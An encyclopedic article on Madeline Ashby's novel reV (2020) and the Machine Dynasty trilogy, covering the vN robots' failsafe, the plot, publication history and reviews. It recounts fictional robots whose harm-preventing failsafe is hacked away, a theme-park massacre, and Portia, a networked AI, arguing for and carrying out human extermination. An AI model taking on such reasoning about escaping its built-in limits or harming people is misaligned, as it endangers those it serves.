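# Madeline Ashby's reV (2020), the last novel of the Machine Dynasty

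## The vN, their failsafe and the first two novels

*reV* (2020) is a science fiction novel by Madeline Ashby, the third and last in her Machine Dynasty series. The series follows the vN, humanoid robots that copy themselves and were built to be unable to hurt humans. In *reV* they are losing that restraint, and robots and people fight over what happens next. Ashby was born in California and moved to Canada as a young adult, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Ashby, Madeline*. She lives in Toronto and works as a novelist and foresight consultant. She told the fiction magazine PSTD that she had written "science fiction prototypes" for Intel Labs, the Institute for the Future and others.

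Nearly everything the characters of *reV* quarrel about goes back to *vN* (2012) and *iD* (2013), and to one piece of engineering in particular.

### A church's robots

The name vN is short for von Neumann, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out a theory of machines that build copies of themselves. The prologue to *vN*, reprinted in StoryBundle's *The Complete Machine Dynasty by Madeline Ashby*, introduces the robots' funder, New Eden Ministries, Inc., a global megachurch that expects the Rapture at any moment. (Many American evangelicals believe that in the Rapture God will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else to face years of catastrophe.) New Eden collected donations, bought real estate and put the proceeds into programmable matter, language processing and software for reading emotions. It intended the robots as a parting gift to the people left behind,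 who would need company and help. In the first chapter, available in StoryBundle's *vN*, a prison guard tells the heroine that the church also gave vN working sexual anatomy so that people could indulge themselves without sin.

The Rapture does not come, and members of the church's youth groups sue its pastor, Jonah LeMarque, and many of his council over the use of their bodies as models in a pornographic game. To pay the settlement, the church sells licences to the vN patents, and the robots enter ordinary commerce. LeMarque goes to prison but insists on keeping the failsafe, the built-in restraint that stops a vN from harming people, proprietary. He claims this will prevent anyone from ever turning the vN against human beings, and the judge who sentences him is the first to remark on the irony.

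By the time the story opens, some vN work at snack counters and restaurants, some are married to humans, though the marriages have no legal standing, and some sleep rough and eat electronic waste. Each belongs to a clade, a line of vN that share one body and face and were designed for one kind of work. The heroine's clade began as nurses. Jack, the human husband of a nursing vN, worries in the prologue that he may one day kiss the wrong woman as she walks through the door. The heroine's partner, Javier, comes from a forestry clade, so he can make enormous leaps and has photosynthetic skin. Members of some clades can talk silently over a private network, but the nurses don't have one.

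A vN eats metals and other raw materials for energy and repair, and when it has eaten enough, the repair process starts building a whole new robot inside its body. Ashby calls this iteration. It looks like pregnancy and happens to male models too (Javier has thirteen sons by the end of *vN*). How fast the child grows depends on how much it eats. The principal of the local school, who turns out to be a vN, reached full size in a year, while Jack and his wife Charlotte have kept their daughter Amy at kindergarten size for five years by underfeeding her.

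Reviewers disagree about how exact the copies are. The critic James Nicoll, in *Runaway Robot*, describes iterations as identical to the parent in design and basic programming, though without the parent's memories, so one robot's fault puts its whole clade under suspicion. Boing Boing (2012) describes them as randomly varied and already evolving. The plot requires some of both. Nobody would hunt Amy for what her grandmother did if defects didn't run in the family, but her grandmother has to make many daughters and discard the failures to get the one she wants.

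### What the failsafe does

A vN has to recognise a person as human before it can protect them. The prologue of the second novel, reprinted in StoryBundle's *iD by Madeline Ashby*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Derek, an engineer at New Eden, warns the church's archbishops that they are tying the definition of humanity to the reading of emotional expressions, which is hard to engineer and notoriously subjective. He wrote his thesis on a girl whom a ferryman shot because a system had misread her face. The archbishops show little interest. At home, Derek's own prototype, Susie, has concluded from his flat manner that he must be an android sent to test her, and she stabs him with a screwdriver to make sure. She accepts him as human only when he bleeds, weeps and curses. The failsafe then works as designed, but too late to prevent the stabbing. She stammers, repeats the words "real boy"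 faster and faster, and collapses.

The failsafe can also respond to a vN as if she were human. In *iD*, Amy believes that Javier loves her only because her human upbringing made her human enough to trigger his failsafe.

Seeing a human suffer triggers the failsafe, whoever causes the suffering. When a teenager slices his hand beside a lake in the first novel, Charlotte fixes her eyes on the sand, a homeless vN hides his head in his arms and the robot at the snack counter shuts its eyes. Images can also trigger it. The family's screen delays any programme that carries a warning symbol, and Raets (2012), in *The Electric Things Have Their Life Too*, notes that the wrong action scene on television can throw a vN into a helpless frenzy. Even imagining suffering may be enough. Javier begins to stutter when he imagines that a submarine might have a crew, and what a fast ascent would do to them.

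Accounts differ slightly on what the robot must then do. Rob Wolf, introducing a 2020 interview with Ashby in *Madeline Ashby, "ReV" (Angry Robot, 2012)*, says it must choose between helping a human in danger and self-destructing. Smorgasbook (2016) observes that in practice the robots look away and stay out of it. Ashby's text shows both behaviours. Amy explains to her father that vN guide migrants through the desert because they have to help, even where helping is illegal, yet in the same prologue no robot at the lake helps the bleeding boy. Charlotte offers to, since her clade has medical software, but Jack tells her that the software is switched off and that he won't have her shorting out over a careless kid. Helping and looking away are consistent if the failsafe responds to the robot's own distress, which the robot can end by removing the harm or by not seeing it.

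A vN that can neither help nor look away breaks down. It repeats itself, its memory becomes corrupted, and it "bluescreens", falling into a stupor that may be permanent. A camp at Redmond, near Seattle, tries to restart vN in this state.

The failsafe is a cruel safety device that also leaves vN unable to refuse people, and the characters disagree about whether it amounts to love. In the sixth chapter of *vN*, published on Tor.com as *vN (Excerpt)* (2012), a restaurant owner named Shari assures Amy that vN cannot help loving humans, however badly humans behave. Amy thinks the failsafe is different from love: "I think it just makes us sick." She is a poor witness, though, because her own failsafe does not work. As io9's *The Most Messed Up Book About Robot Consciousness Ever* points out, the explanation changes with the speaker, and Shari's version gains support over the course of the novel.

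Ashby told Wolf that the failsafe "became a way to talk about free will and consent", and she explores both mostly through Javier. He reflects in *iD* that his lovers "knew he couldn't say no". They called him attentive and caring, but he considered his behaviour self-preservation, because hurting them would have fried his mind. Marina Berlin recounts in Strange Horizons how a woman Javier loved sold one of his children to a paedophile, and he could neither stop her nor stop loving her. Berlin objects that Ashby never explains how an aversion to human pain turns into obedience. The complaint is fair, though *iD* partly answers it. Javier's own pleasure depends entirely on the signs of pleasure he reads in the other person. A machine built that way has few feelings of its own to set against a human's wishes, because so much of what it feels comes from the human.

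The failsafe recalls Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. These forbid a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction, require it to obey human orders unless they conflict with this, and let it protect itself when doing so conflicts with neither duty. Asimov's robots can reason about their rules, whereas the failsafe is a reflex, which Smorgasbook compares to a fatal allergic reaction. It keeps the ban on injury but only weakly enforces the duty to prevent harm, since a robot can look away. The vN have no general law of obedience, but forced affection often makes them comply with humans, above all in sex. The failsafe also overrides self-preservation, since it can destroy a robot without helping the injured human.

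Ashby spoke to PSTD of "the total absurdity of the Three Laws". She said she had never connected emotionally with Asimov's stories about them, which she called riddles, programming problems in the form of fiction. Nicoll draws a harsher conclusion from *vN*, arguing that human slaves at least keep their own thoughts, while robots like the vN must be content with whatever people do to them.

### The exception for nurses

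Nurses have to cause pain when they give injections or set broken bones, and a vN with the ordinary failsafe would collapse at the first injection. As Salon Futura's *Rev* recounts the backstory, the nursing clade therefore needs special programming that lets it do such things, and a nursing vN called Portia works out how to subvert that programming until she can harm humans at will. The weakness is that once a robot may cause pain for the patient's good, the patient's safety depends on how the robot classifies what it is doing.

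In the text of *iD*, humans play a larger part in this. Ashby writes in the second chapter that a group of "kinky hackers" broke the failsafe in some of the vN designed for nursing. Those robots escaped into the deserts of the American Southwest with Portia as their leader, and she began breeding for the fault. She iterated repeatedly and killed the daughters who fell short. Only Charlotte met her standard, and Charlotte ran away when she found out about the others. The two versions agree that the failsafe failed in the nurses and that Portia turned the fault into a lasting ability. They differ over who caused the failure, and on that point the novel's own wording should count for more than a reviewer's recap.

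Charlotte's flight takes her to Oakland and to Jack, who knows none of this. Amy is their daughter, and Portia wants her.

### What happens in *vN* and *iD*

Amy's grandmother Portia arrives at Amy's kindergarten graduation, barefoot and starving, with Charlotte's face. She throws a little boy across the room and kills him. Amy sees her mother losing the fight that follows and bites Portia. She doesn't mean to do more than bite, but years of hunger have filled Amy with corrosive digestive fluid, and once she starts she can't stop. She eats Portia whole and grows to adult size within moments. Then she kneels calmly beside the dead boy, when any other vN would be twitching on the floor.

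Summaries of this scene disagree about the source of Amy's immunity. SF Encyclopedia attributes it to her swallowing her grandmother's mind, while Nicoll treats the fault as hereditary, which agrees better with the clade's history in *iD*. After Amy eats Portia, the old robot survives as a partition in Amy's memory, where she comments on everything, urges violence and sometimes takes control of the body they share. Ashby told PSTD that for Portia she had in mind Siân Phillips as Livia, the poisoning matriarch of the television series *I, Claudius*.

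The rest of *vN* is a chase. Amy flees with Javier, looks after his youngest son when the boy bluescreens, and waits tables at a robot-themed restaurant while the authorities round up every vN with her face. She ends up in Redmond, where government-funded scientists try to break her, and then in the sea, where she is absorbed by a huge mass of vN that has been living on the bottom and eating container ships. She uses its combined processing power to push Portia out of her mind, returns after three days, and raises a floating island from its body as a refuge for her kind. She tells Javier that Portia is quarantined underneath, but when he asks whether Portia is really gone, she says it isn't that easy.

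*iD* begins on that island a year later and centers on Javier. He wants Amy to remove his failsafe so that he can choose her freely. She has refused to sleep with him because he cannot choose, but she also refuses to remove the failsafe. Kara.Reviews' *Review of iD* attributes her reluctance to worries about consent. In the novel, Amy gives a less noble reason. She is jealous, and to remake him she would have to see everything he has ever done and everyone he did it with. Meanwhile, to stop an attack, she knocks out the whole island with an electromagnetic pulse, including Javier and his sons. Javier promptly objects that she didn't ask first.

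They lose the island because of her refusal. A boat brings a pastor from New Eden, and the humans get in through the one defence Amy has left down. Kalafudra's *Re-Read* (2021) says that people use Javier's failsafe against him and his world falls apart. Nicoll, in *Reviews by Contributor*, says they use it to make Javier kill Amy, while Reactor's *Cracking the Failsafe* (2013) says she is "apparently" killed. The plan has an obvious flaw, because Amy was also Portia's jailer. With Amy gone, Portia escapes as a bodiless intelligence and starts taking revenge through the world's technology.

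Javier spends the rest of the book using theft, blackmail and seduction to look for a backup copy of Amy, a search that leads him toward Mecha, the vN city in Japan. Along the way he discovers a human plot to wipe out his species. Reactor found that the story drags and wanders here, and Kara.Reviews complained that all of Javier's plans collapse as soon as he tries them, so he is always reacting. That is a weakness in a thriller, but it suits Javier fairly well, because he has never been in a position to carry out a plan of his own.

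Javier gets Amy back. When *reV* opens, they are living in Mecha with their children, and nobody can eat Portia because she is spread across the internet.

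## How a planned pair of novels became a trilogy finished in 2020

*reV* came out seven years after *iD*. A change of ownership at Ashby's publisher, Angry Robot, during that time explains only a small part of the gap. By late 2014 she already knew who would narrate the third book and where it would open, and she finished it in 2019.

### The pitch and the contract

The series grew out of a short story about a man who discovers that his wife and daughter are machines. Ashby told PSTD that she came to see this as a *Twilight Zone* plot. She decided the better story was about robots dealing with other robots. She kept the family, and the short story became the prologue to *vN*.

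Ashby was still writing the novel in the summer of 2009, when she went to Worldcon, the annual world science fiction convention, in Montreal. Jetse de Vries, who had edited an anthology that included one of her stories, introduced her to the editors of Angry Robot, an imprint HarperCollins UK had started only that July, according to Locus' *Angry Robot's New Home* (2010). In Gizmodo's *When a robot girl loses her inhibitions, it can only end badly* (July 2011), Ashby described the pitch as a nice long chat during which she nervously clutched a plush toy. Nine years later, in Locus' *Madeline Ashby*, she described it as an embarrassment. She was 26, had no one-line summary of the book, and talked at the editors for half an hour at a very loud party. She noticed, though, that a book about an angry robot suited the firm's name.

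The sale took almost two more years. Angry Robot left HarperCollins in 2010 and became an imprint of Osprey, a publisher of military history. Several other publishers turned *vN* down. Ashby rewrote the opening after watching David Cronenberg's film *A History of Violence* with the horror writer David Nickle, whom she later married. The film opens with a peaceful small-town scene that turns violent, and *vN* opens in much the same way at a kindergarten graduation. Angry Robot expressed interest in December 2010 and bought the book in June 2011.

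Ashby told Locus that her publisher bought the series "as a duology, and then they wanted another one." She didn't say when they asked, but it was before April 2014, when she first mentioned the third book on io9. The second novel, *iD*, ends with Portia loose in the world's networks, which suggests that the request came while Ashby was still working on it, though she may simply have wanted an open ending.

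The third book depends on an idea at least as old as the contract. Ashby finished the submission draft of *vN* after the first year of a design degree, during which she had spent months hearing people discuss iterative design. She told Gizmodo that self-copying machines could treat their offspring as prototypes and kill the unsatisfactory ones, since they would have none of the hormones or customs that would stop a human parent. Portia breeds her daughters this way.

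The first two novels came out less than a year apart. Angry Robot released *vN* on 31 July 2012, and Locus' *New Books, 25 June* (2013) lists the release dates of *iD* as 25 June 2013 in the United States and 4 July in Britain.

### The sale of Angry Robot

Ashby's next book for Angry Robot was going to be *Company Town*, a standalone novel about a bodyguard for a sex workers' union in a city built around a dying oil rig. She introduced it in io9's *Brace Yourself* in April 2014, when it was due to be published that October. In a footnote, she promised a third Machine Dynasty novel called *Rev*, "also about the Rapture".

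That June, Osprey began a strategic review. Angry Robot closed its young adult and crime imprints, blaming "market saturation", as Publishers Weekly reported, but promised to raise its science fiction output from two titles a month to three. The Bookseller's *Osprey sells off Watkins, Angry Robot and Nourish* reports that an investment firm, Alcuin Capital Partners, soon put Angry Robot and two sister imprints into administration, a British insolvency procedure. In a statement reported in Books+Publishing's *Osprey sells Watkins, Angry Robot and Nourish imprints* (2014), Osprey's managing director said that the company had done this reluctantly, to protect the parts of the group that were still profitable.

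Etan Ilfeld, an American entrepreneur who owned the Watkins bookshop in London, bought all three imprints around the end of September 2014. He called himself a "die-hard sci-fi fan" and kept the staff, according to Locus' *Angry Robot Sold* (2014). Marc Gascoigne, Angry Robot's founder and publisher, told Moher (2014) that the break-up of the Osprey group had been very complicated and that he and his colleagues had been unable to answer worried questions for months. He expected the 2015 schedule to be back on track soon.

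The promise to keep the staff came too late for Ashby, whose editor had already left without editing *Company Town*. In io9's *Madeline Ashby's Warped Singularity Novel Company Town Is Coming Soon!*, she said that because the book was delayed, she had told the authors reading it for cover quotes that there was no rush. One of them offered to show it to his own editor at Tor Books, Tor proposed an approach that she liked, and the novel changed publishers. Other Angry Robot authors had already signed with Tor, but io9 thought that Ashby might be the first to move a book from one publisher to the other. Ashby had hoped it would come out in autumn 2015, but The Speculative Herald's *Company Town by Madeline Ashby* (2016) reviewed it the following May, after what the reviewer called a significant delay.

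The Machine Dynasty stayed with Angry Robot. When readers asked about the move, Ashby replied on her blog that *Rev* would end the series and be her last book with Angry Robot. She was therefore committed to finishing a trilogy for a publisher she was leaving, after losing the editor she had worked with there. This probably made the work harder, though she has not said that it delayed her.

### What she had already decided

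The io9 article about the move to Tor dates from the last weeks of 2014 or the first days of 2015. In *News you can use*, on Ashby's blog, the post announcing the move comes after one written at the World Fantasy Convention in Washington in November 2014. It comes before her announcement of an anthology of James Bond stories, which she could edit because Ian Fleming's books entered the public domain in Canada at the start of 2015. By early 2015 io9 was also referring to the Tor deal as old news.

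Ashby described *Rev* in that article, and her description fits the novel that came out more than five years later. "This third novel takes place from Portia's perspective," she told io9. It would begin in a theme park based on old British horror films, with vN playing sexy vampires and "going Westworld on everybody". In the 1973 film *Westworld*, the robots of an amusement park start killing the guests. The published *reV* opens in such a park, Hammerburg, and Portia narrates most of the novel. The first sentence of the publisher's description also includes the Rapture that Ashby had mentioned in April 2014.

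So Ashby already had the narrator, the opening and the religious theme, but she didn't hint at the ending in either of her 2014 remarks. The first sign of it is the question, in an early version of the publisher's blurb, of whether Amy can get her family to the stars before Portia destroys every chance of escape. Worlds Without End, a science fiction database, prints this blurb directly below a notice that publication "has been delayed to 2020". Angry Robot kept the question almost word for word in 2020.

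### The dates that passed

Early in 2015 Gascoigne announced that Angry Robot would return to a full schedule in March and publish 27 books that year. He named *Rev* as one of them in io9's *Good News*. Online catalogues followed the publisher's plans, and the novel database FictionDB still lists a Kindle edition dated May 2015, a trade paperback dated May 2017 and another e-book dated September 2017.

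None of these entries shows that the book was on sale. Catalogues copy dates that publishers supply in advance, and often keep the entries when publication is delayed. The ISBNs, which identify a book in a particular format, make it fairly clear that the paperback and e-book listed for 2017 are the 2020 editions under old dates. FictionDB calls the May 2017 paperback a first edition, but Angry Robot's page for the novel gives the same ISBN to the North American paperback of July 2020. The September 2017 e-book also has the same ISBN as Angry Robot's 2020 e-book.

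According to Author Wars, Angry Robot published one Machine Dynasty book in 2017, a new paperback of the first volume, *vN*. The reissue may have been meant to prepare readers for the last volume, and the timing fits, but nobody involved has said so.

Readers saw each release date pass without the book. The blogger garik16 (2020) writes in *SciFi/Fantasy Book Review* that he had read the first two novels and seen Amazon list the third for release shortly after the second. He eventually gave up waiting, then read an advance copy in 2020.

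### Why it took so long

The sale of Angry Robot delayed books on its list. Gascoigne told io9 that two first novels, Ferrett Steinmetz's *Flex* and Carrie Patel's *The Buried Life*, had been due in the fall of 2014 and would come out in March 2015, about half a year late. If *Rev* had been ready, it would presumably have appeared in 2015 too.

Ashby had not finished reV when she announced her move to Tor. "First I have to finish Rev, for Angry Robot," she wrote on her blog. There is little evidence of why the writing took until 2019. In the extracts from her 2020 interview that Locus put online, she goes straight from the contract to the day she finished, remarking only that it came "after so long".

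Ashby had plenty of other work. In February 2016 she told PSTD that *Company Town* would come out that year and a second Tor novel, tentatively called *Upstart*, in 2017. She also wrote a newspaper column and worked as a consultant. She and Nickle edited the Bond anthology, which came out in 2015, and she was one of the writers of *Orphan Black: The Next Chapter* (2019), a serial that continued the television series about clones. It is reasonable to guess that this work made *reV* a lower priority.

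The plot may have been a bigger obstacle. One reviewer reports that the acknowledgements of *reV* mention several attempted solutions, which sounds as if Ashby knew how the story began and kept trying different ways to reach the end. Writing Portia does not seem to have been the problem. Ashby told PSTD that the character's voice "flowed from me all too easily". The interviewer had also asked where Portia's story was heading, but Ashby compared her personality to that of Norma Desmond, the deluded film star of *Sunset Boulevard*, and revealed nothing about the plot. She may have been avoiding spoilers, or she may not have known yet.

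A later remark by Ashby offers weak support for this reading. In The Fantasy Hive's *Women in SFF Author Spotlight* (2020), she said that for much of her career she had not outlined "very much or very well". She learned to outline for *Orphan Black*, because the writers had to plan together, and it gave her more confidence. If that work overlapped with the last stretch of *reV*, it could have helped her finish, but she didn't connect the two. Asked in the same interview how she motivates herself, she said the answer is different for everyone and listed possible reasons for not writing, among them children, social media, depression and not knowing what happens next in the story. She did not mention *reV*, so the list is not clearly about her own procrastination.

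Gascoigne left Angry Robot at the end of 2018, and the firm advertised for a commissioning editor to run its science fiction list, as Locus' *Gascoigne to Leave Angry Robot* (2018) reported. Between *iD* and Ashby's delivery of the trilogy's last book, the firm lost both her editor and its founder. It is unknown whether the turnover delayed her.

### Geneva and publication

Ashby finished *reV* in Geneva in 2019, while she was there for AI for Good, a United Nations conference on artificial intelligence. She enjoyed the coincidence. "I completed a book about AI at a conference about AI," she told Locus, in the city where Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*. (Shelley began it in 1816 in a village just outside Geneva and finished it in England.)

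The magazine SciFiNow revealed the cover and announced a firm date, 14 July 2020, in a piece that survives as Amazing Stories' *ReV by Madeline Ashby announcement and exclusive cover reveal*. This time the date held, and Angry Robot published the paperback and e-book that day. Ashby told readers on her blog that the book was out "For real, this time!" Angry Robot's website filed the novel under "Family Feuds", "The End of Days" and "Internet Ex-Portia".

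Four weeks later, on 11 August, Angry Robot released all three novels in one volume, which The Fantasy Hive described as e-book only. The volume is listed as *The Machine Dynasty Omnibus* at Penguin Random House and as *The Complete Machine Dynasty* elsewhere, with the same ISBN.

Sources disagree about the length of *reV*. Author Wars gives two page counts for the e-book, 282 from Amazon and 289 from Kobo, but e-books have no fixed pages, so the small difference is meaningless. For the paperback, Author Wars gives 400 pages, as does Penguin's Australian site, which dates the book to October 2020. That figure is suspiciously round and may be an estimate the publisher supplied before the book was typeset. Some booksellers date the British paperback to 2022, and the Swiss shop Lehmanns calls it a new edition, but it has the same ISBN as the 2020 edition and is more likely a reprint.

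## What Amy, Portia and the human governments want in reV

The first chapter of *reV* is set in Hammerburg, the horror theme park that Ashby had described to io9 years earlier. Two women named Ashleigh and Tiffany have won a trip there, according to Library Journal's review. The name recalls Hammer, the British studio that made many of the old Dracula films, and the park copies their castles and villages. According to Salon Futura, women who have read too much *Twilight* come to sleep with vN who play vampires and werewolves, and guests can also drive a stake through a vampire, cut off his head, or burn a woman from the village as a witch.

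Each of these killings actually destroys a vN, so the park needs rapid iteration to replace its dead. Because iterations don't inherit memories, a replacement can fill the role, but the robot who played it is gone for good. The failsafe protects the guests and leaves the staff unable to fight back.

When the failsafe stops working, the vN of Hammerburg slaughter the guests. They are among the first freed vN, as garik16 notes, and they have about as strong a case for violence as anyone in the trilogy, because people have been killing them for fun. But they kill the guests indiscriminately. A visitor who came for a romance with a vampire did less wrong than one who came to burn a witch, even if she too was enjoying someone who couldn't refuse her.

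### Who removed the failsafe

Accounts of how the vN got free differ. Salon Futura credits Amy, who has worked out how to patch other vN and begun distributing the patch. garik16 also describes removing the failsafe as Amy's plan, already under way when the book opens. Library Journal reports that contaminated food overrides the failsafe at Hammerburg. Angry Robot's page for the novel and Ashby's website credit Portia, who "finally achieves her objective of freeing the vN". The publisher's page also says that the failsafe "has been hacked", without naming a hacker.

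The patch may have been delivered through the food, though this is a guess, since neither reviewer makes the connection. A vN builds and repairs its body out of what it eats, so food would be a good way to get a patch into many robots at once, especially at a park that has to feed them heavily to keep them iterating. The publisher's copy credits Portia with freeing the vN, but Amy is much more likely to have done it. Portia bred the fault that Amy inherited, so she made the patch possible only in a loose sense. The copy is also poor evidence about the plot, since garik16, who had read the novel, thought the marketing summary was badly off and wondered how much the story had changed since Ashby first announced it.

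This is a reversal for Amy, who in *iD* refused to remove Javier's failsafe even when he asked. The cure also raises the problem of consent that Ashby had explored through the failsafe. If the patch did travel in food, the vN at Hammerburg never agreed to it. Somebody altered their minds without asking, much as Amy once knocked out her whole island. The best defence of the patch is that it forces nothing on them afterwards. A freed vN can go on loving humans, and Javier wanted that choice. But freedom also makes the vN less safe, because humans now hunt those who have it.

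### Amy's plan for Mars

Amy lives with Javier and their children in Mecha, which Salon Futura places on an island in Nagasaki harbour. Mecha is supposed to be a haven where vN and humans live side by side. Amy does not trust it to last and is secretly working on a way to take all the vN to Mars.

Amy has reason to want the vN to move to Mars, since she has already lost her island to human intruders, and Mecha is even easier for humans to reach. The move would put the vN out of range without killing anybody, and it would also rid humans of the beings they fear. The vN eat metal and can live on the sea floor, so they are better suited to another planet than humans are. The journey is the weak part of the plan, and one Spanish-language reviewer on NetGalley complained that Ashby skips over the technical difficulties as if by magic.

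Amy spares humans and looks for a peaceful way out, but not out of affection. Ashby told PSTD that Amy does not love or even like humans the way a vN is supposed to, and that she will choose her own kind over the people who built them. Amy also has no working failsafe, which makes her the best available counterexample to the idea that only the failsafe keeps vN from murdering humans. She is a single case, though, and an unusual one, because a human father raised her at a human pace.

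Amy's timing is harder to defend. She frees vN before she has anywhere to take them, and after Hammerburg every human government has a reason to act before she is ready. Ashby said in the same interview that Amy's innocence sometimes keeps her from thinking through the consequences of her actions. She was talking about Amy in the first novel, but the description also fits the patch.

### Portia's case for striking first

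Portia expects humans to destroy the free vN unless someone stops them, and she doubts that Amy's ships will be ready in time. She has good evidence, because in *iD* Javier uncovered a human plot to wipe out the vN even though nearly all of them still had their failsafes and could not have hurt anyone. Now that some vN can hurt people, she has no reason to expect humans to be gentler. Salon Futura's reviewer found it hard not to believe that she is right.

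The danger Portia describes is real, but it doesn't by itself justify extermination. If humans may soon have a weapon that could kill every vN, waiting puts the whole species at risk, and killing the humans first removes that risk. But her reasoning also depends heavily on her placing no value on human lives. Anyone who gave them some value would try to find the weapon and destroy it, and would go further only if that failed.

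Portia also kills to improve her mood. When a conversation annoys her, she arranges a few deaths somewhere in the world. Ashby told PSTD that Portia is profoundly vain, knows that she is stronger and more beautiful than any human, and feeds her vanity by killing humans. These murders don't protect any vN, and they give governments their best reason to want the weapon that Portia fears.

### The governments and Project Aelph

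The humans are frightened for good reason. Each vN is far stronger than a person, and thinks and communicates faster. The vN can multiply as quickly as they can eat. Portia is in every networked machine, so an ordinary military response would rely on equipment she can enter.

After Hammerburg, the authorities turn to Jonah LeMarque, the imprisoned pastor who had the vN created. He is supposed to have prepared a secret plan, Project Aelph, for disposing of the vN if they ever became troublesome. Salon Futura calls the plan the governments' only hope and adds that LeMarque knows very well how much his bargaining position has improved. His church had exploited children, and the states that locked him up now need his help. If Project Aelph exists, it also casts doubt on his old assurances about the failsafe, because he had prepared for the failsafe not to be enough.

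The Spanish-language reviewer on NetGalley says the governments are looking for a means of extermination to use if it becomes necessary. That is the most favourable reading of their position, since a state has a duty to protect its citizens, Portia is already killing them, and a government can hold a weapon in reserve without using it. But Project Aelph would apparently not distinguish between the killers at Hammerburg and a vN waiting tables with its failsafe intact. None of the reviewers explains how it works, but it might also miss Portia, the worst offender, because she no longer has a body and a weapon against vN bodies would not affect her.

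The humans' one real advantage over Portia is paper. She can search anything digital, but the same NetGalley reviewer points out that she can't look into documents that exist only on paper. She has to find another way to stop a plan she can't read.

### How the dispute ends

By this stage, nobody with much power is trying to make coexistence between humans and vN work. Mecha comes closest to it, but Amy, its best-known resident, is planning to leave. She wants a separation that everyone survives, while the human governments are preparing to dispose of the vN and Portia wants to dispose of the humans.

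Amy and her grandmother disagree most sharply about whether leaving would be enough. Amy's plan assumes that if the vN leave, humans will let them alone. garik16 reads the novel as rejecting that hope, because persecution will happen again if the persecuted simply get away. There is a practical argument for this view even if humans never chase Amy to Mars. Humans hold the patents and know how to build vN, so they could make a new generation with working failsafes and reopen Hammerburg. Amy's plan rescues the vN who exist now but does little for any that humans might build later.

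Portia tends to conflate two arguments for killing humans, self-defence and past abuse. Many humans in the trilogy have abused vN, including children, and one reader reports that *reV* brings back several minor villains from the earlier books and gives them gory deaths. A reader could think those people deserve it and still see no reason to kill their neighbours. Portia doesn't make that distinction, and some of her victims have never harmed a vN.

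She gives away the result in the second chapter. "This is the true story of how I destroyed humanity," she begins. "And saved the world." In *ReV (Madeline Ashby)*, kalafudra (2021) says behind a spoiler warning that Amy and her family leave Earth and head towards Mars, but could not work out how. Another reader describes the extinction of the human race, which Ashby passes over quickly, and a vN paradise on Mars, and was surprised that Amy survives. garik16 disliked an epilogue in which a character comes back from nowhere, and may have meant Amy.

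If that summary is right, Amy and Portia both get what they wanted, since Amy reaches Mars and Portia kills the humans. But their argument remains unsettled, because nobody can now find out whether humans would have left the Martian vN in peace. Portia can say that she saved her family, and Amy could reply that the family was already leaving.

The ending also reverses New Eden's theology. Angry Robot promises that the Rapture "finally comes to pass" in this volume, and when it does, the robots meant for the people left behind go up and the humans stay.

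### Two relatives and a species

The vN barely have a resistance movement. The massacre at Hammerburg is the clearest case of ordinary vN acting together, and no reviewer suggests that Amy or Portia ordered it. The performers there work together and share a grievance, and they attack as soon as they can. After that, Amy and Portia, who belong to the same family, make the important decisions. Amy secretly prepares to move the whole vN species to another planet, apparently without asking them, and Portia decides alone what should happen to the humans.

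Amy is the leading advocate of peace with humans, and Portia of exterminating them. Publicity for the novel presents this as a war between them, and Library Journal also has them fighting each other. garik16 instead describes a détente in which Portia may roam the world's networks and talk to the rest of the family, but not to Amy. Portia finds her granddaughter's altruism maddening, yet she ends up doing what she thinks the family needs to survive. The two accounts are compatible if the fight is mostly over what to do about humans.

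The younger vN are caught between them. Esperanza, whose name is Spanish for "hope", is Amy's daughter, and Xavier is Javier's son. A reviewer on NetGalley says that Amy had mysteriously iterated at the end of *iD* and that the result, presumably Esperanza, is nothing like what one would expect. Neither she nor Xavier seems to have a rival plan for the species. garik16 says they are trying to figure out their lives, something their elders have had little time for. Portia can also reach them when she can't reach Amy. This matters because Portia once killed daughters who disappointed her, and Ashby described her to PSTD as a devouring mother who sees her children as extensions of herself. kalafudra found Portia's dealings with the family the most interesting part of her narration.

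### Portia as narrator

Portia narrates most of the story. According to garik16, the only parts outside her point of view are the Hammerburg chapter and some interludes set in the future. kalafudra also mentions flashbacks from other perspectives, including one about Javier's past. She identifies the interludes as fragments of documents that Portia left behind and somebody later found.

Portia is in every network, so she can report events almost anywhere, like an omniscient narrator. But she is a party to the dispute. Readers see the human governments through someone who wants them dead, and they learn about Amy's hopes mostly from Portia, her grandmother, who thinks those hopes foolish and isn't allowed to speak to her. Portia also jokes about her murders in passing, and a reader who laughs has briefly accepted her view of what the victims were worth. When she calls her account "the true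 story", she is arguing her own case. The fragments make this more obvious. garik16 thought they hinted at a quite different Portia from the one who develops in the main story, so whoever finds them may misunderstand her.

The choice of narrator serves an aim Ashby had for the whole series. She told Wolf that there are plenty of stories about humans who can't tell robots from people, but very few about "robots who are the ones judging what a human being actually is". That judgement was largely a matter of recognition in the first two books, but in *reV* it is moral. In *My Favorite Bit*, a guest post on the author Mary Robinette Kowal's website, Ashby wrote that the robots in these novels struggle to decide "whether humans are humane enough to live". She added that none of her robots wants to become human. They already think of themselves as complete people, and the humans are obstacles to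 them. The struggle she describes fits the family as a whole better than it fits Portia, who decided long ago.

The title fits several sides of the conflict. Salon Futura suggests revision, revolution, revenge or reverend, and a reviewer on NetGalley adds revelation. Revision fits both Amy, who rewrites the vN, and the way vN reproduce, since engineers call each new version of a design a "rev". The reverend is LeMarque. Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, describes the end of the world, which suits a novel about the Rapture. Revenge fits Portia, though the vN of Hammerburg take their revenge before she does.

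## Where reviewers agreed and disagreed about the book

Few critics reviewed *reV*. Library Journal ran a short notice and seems to have been the only trade magazine to cover the book. Salon Futura published a longer review. The other reviews are by bloggers and ordinary readers, several of them members of NetGalley, a site where publishers offer advance copies in the hope of reviews.

The first two novels got more attention. Strange Horizons reviewed *vN* and Reactor reviewed *iD*, but neither appears to have reviewed *reV*, nor does Publishers Weekly. Locus interviewed Ashby in 2020, and it or a Canadian newspaper may also have reviewed the book. A last volume published seven years after the second is awkward to assign, because the reviewer may have to read the first two books as well.

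Penguin Random House's page for the novel makes it look more widely reviewed than it was. Of the ten different quotations on the page, only Library Journal's is about *reV*. The rest praise *vN*, *iD* or Ashby in general. Angry Robot's own page opens with praise for *iD*, and all the advance praise on NetGalley's American site is for the earlier books. Publishers often do this because they have to fill the page before anyone has read the new novel, but shoppers could easily mistake the quotations for reviews of *reV*.

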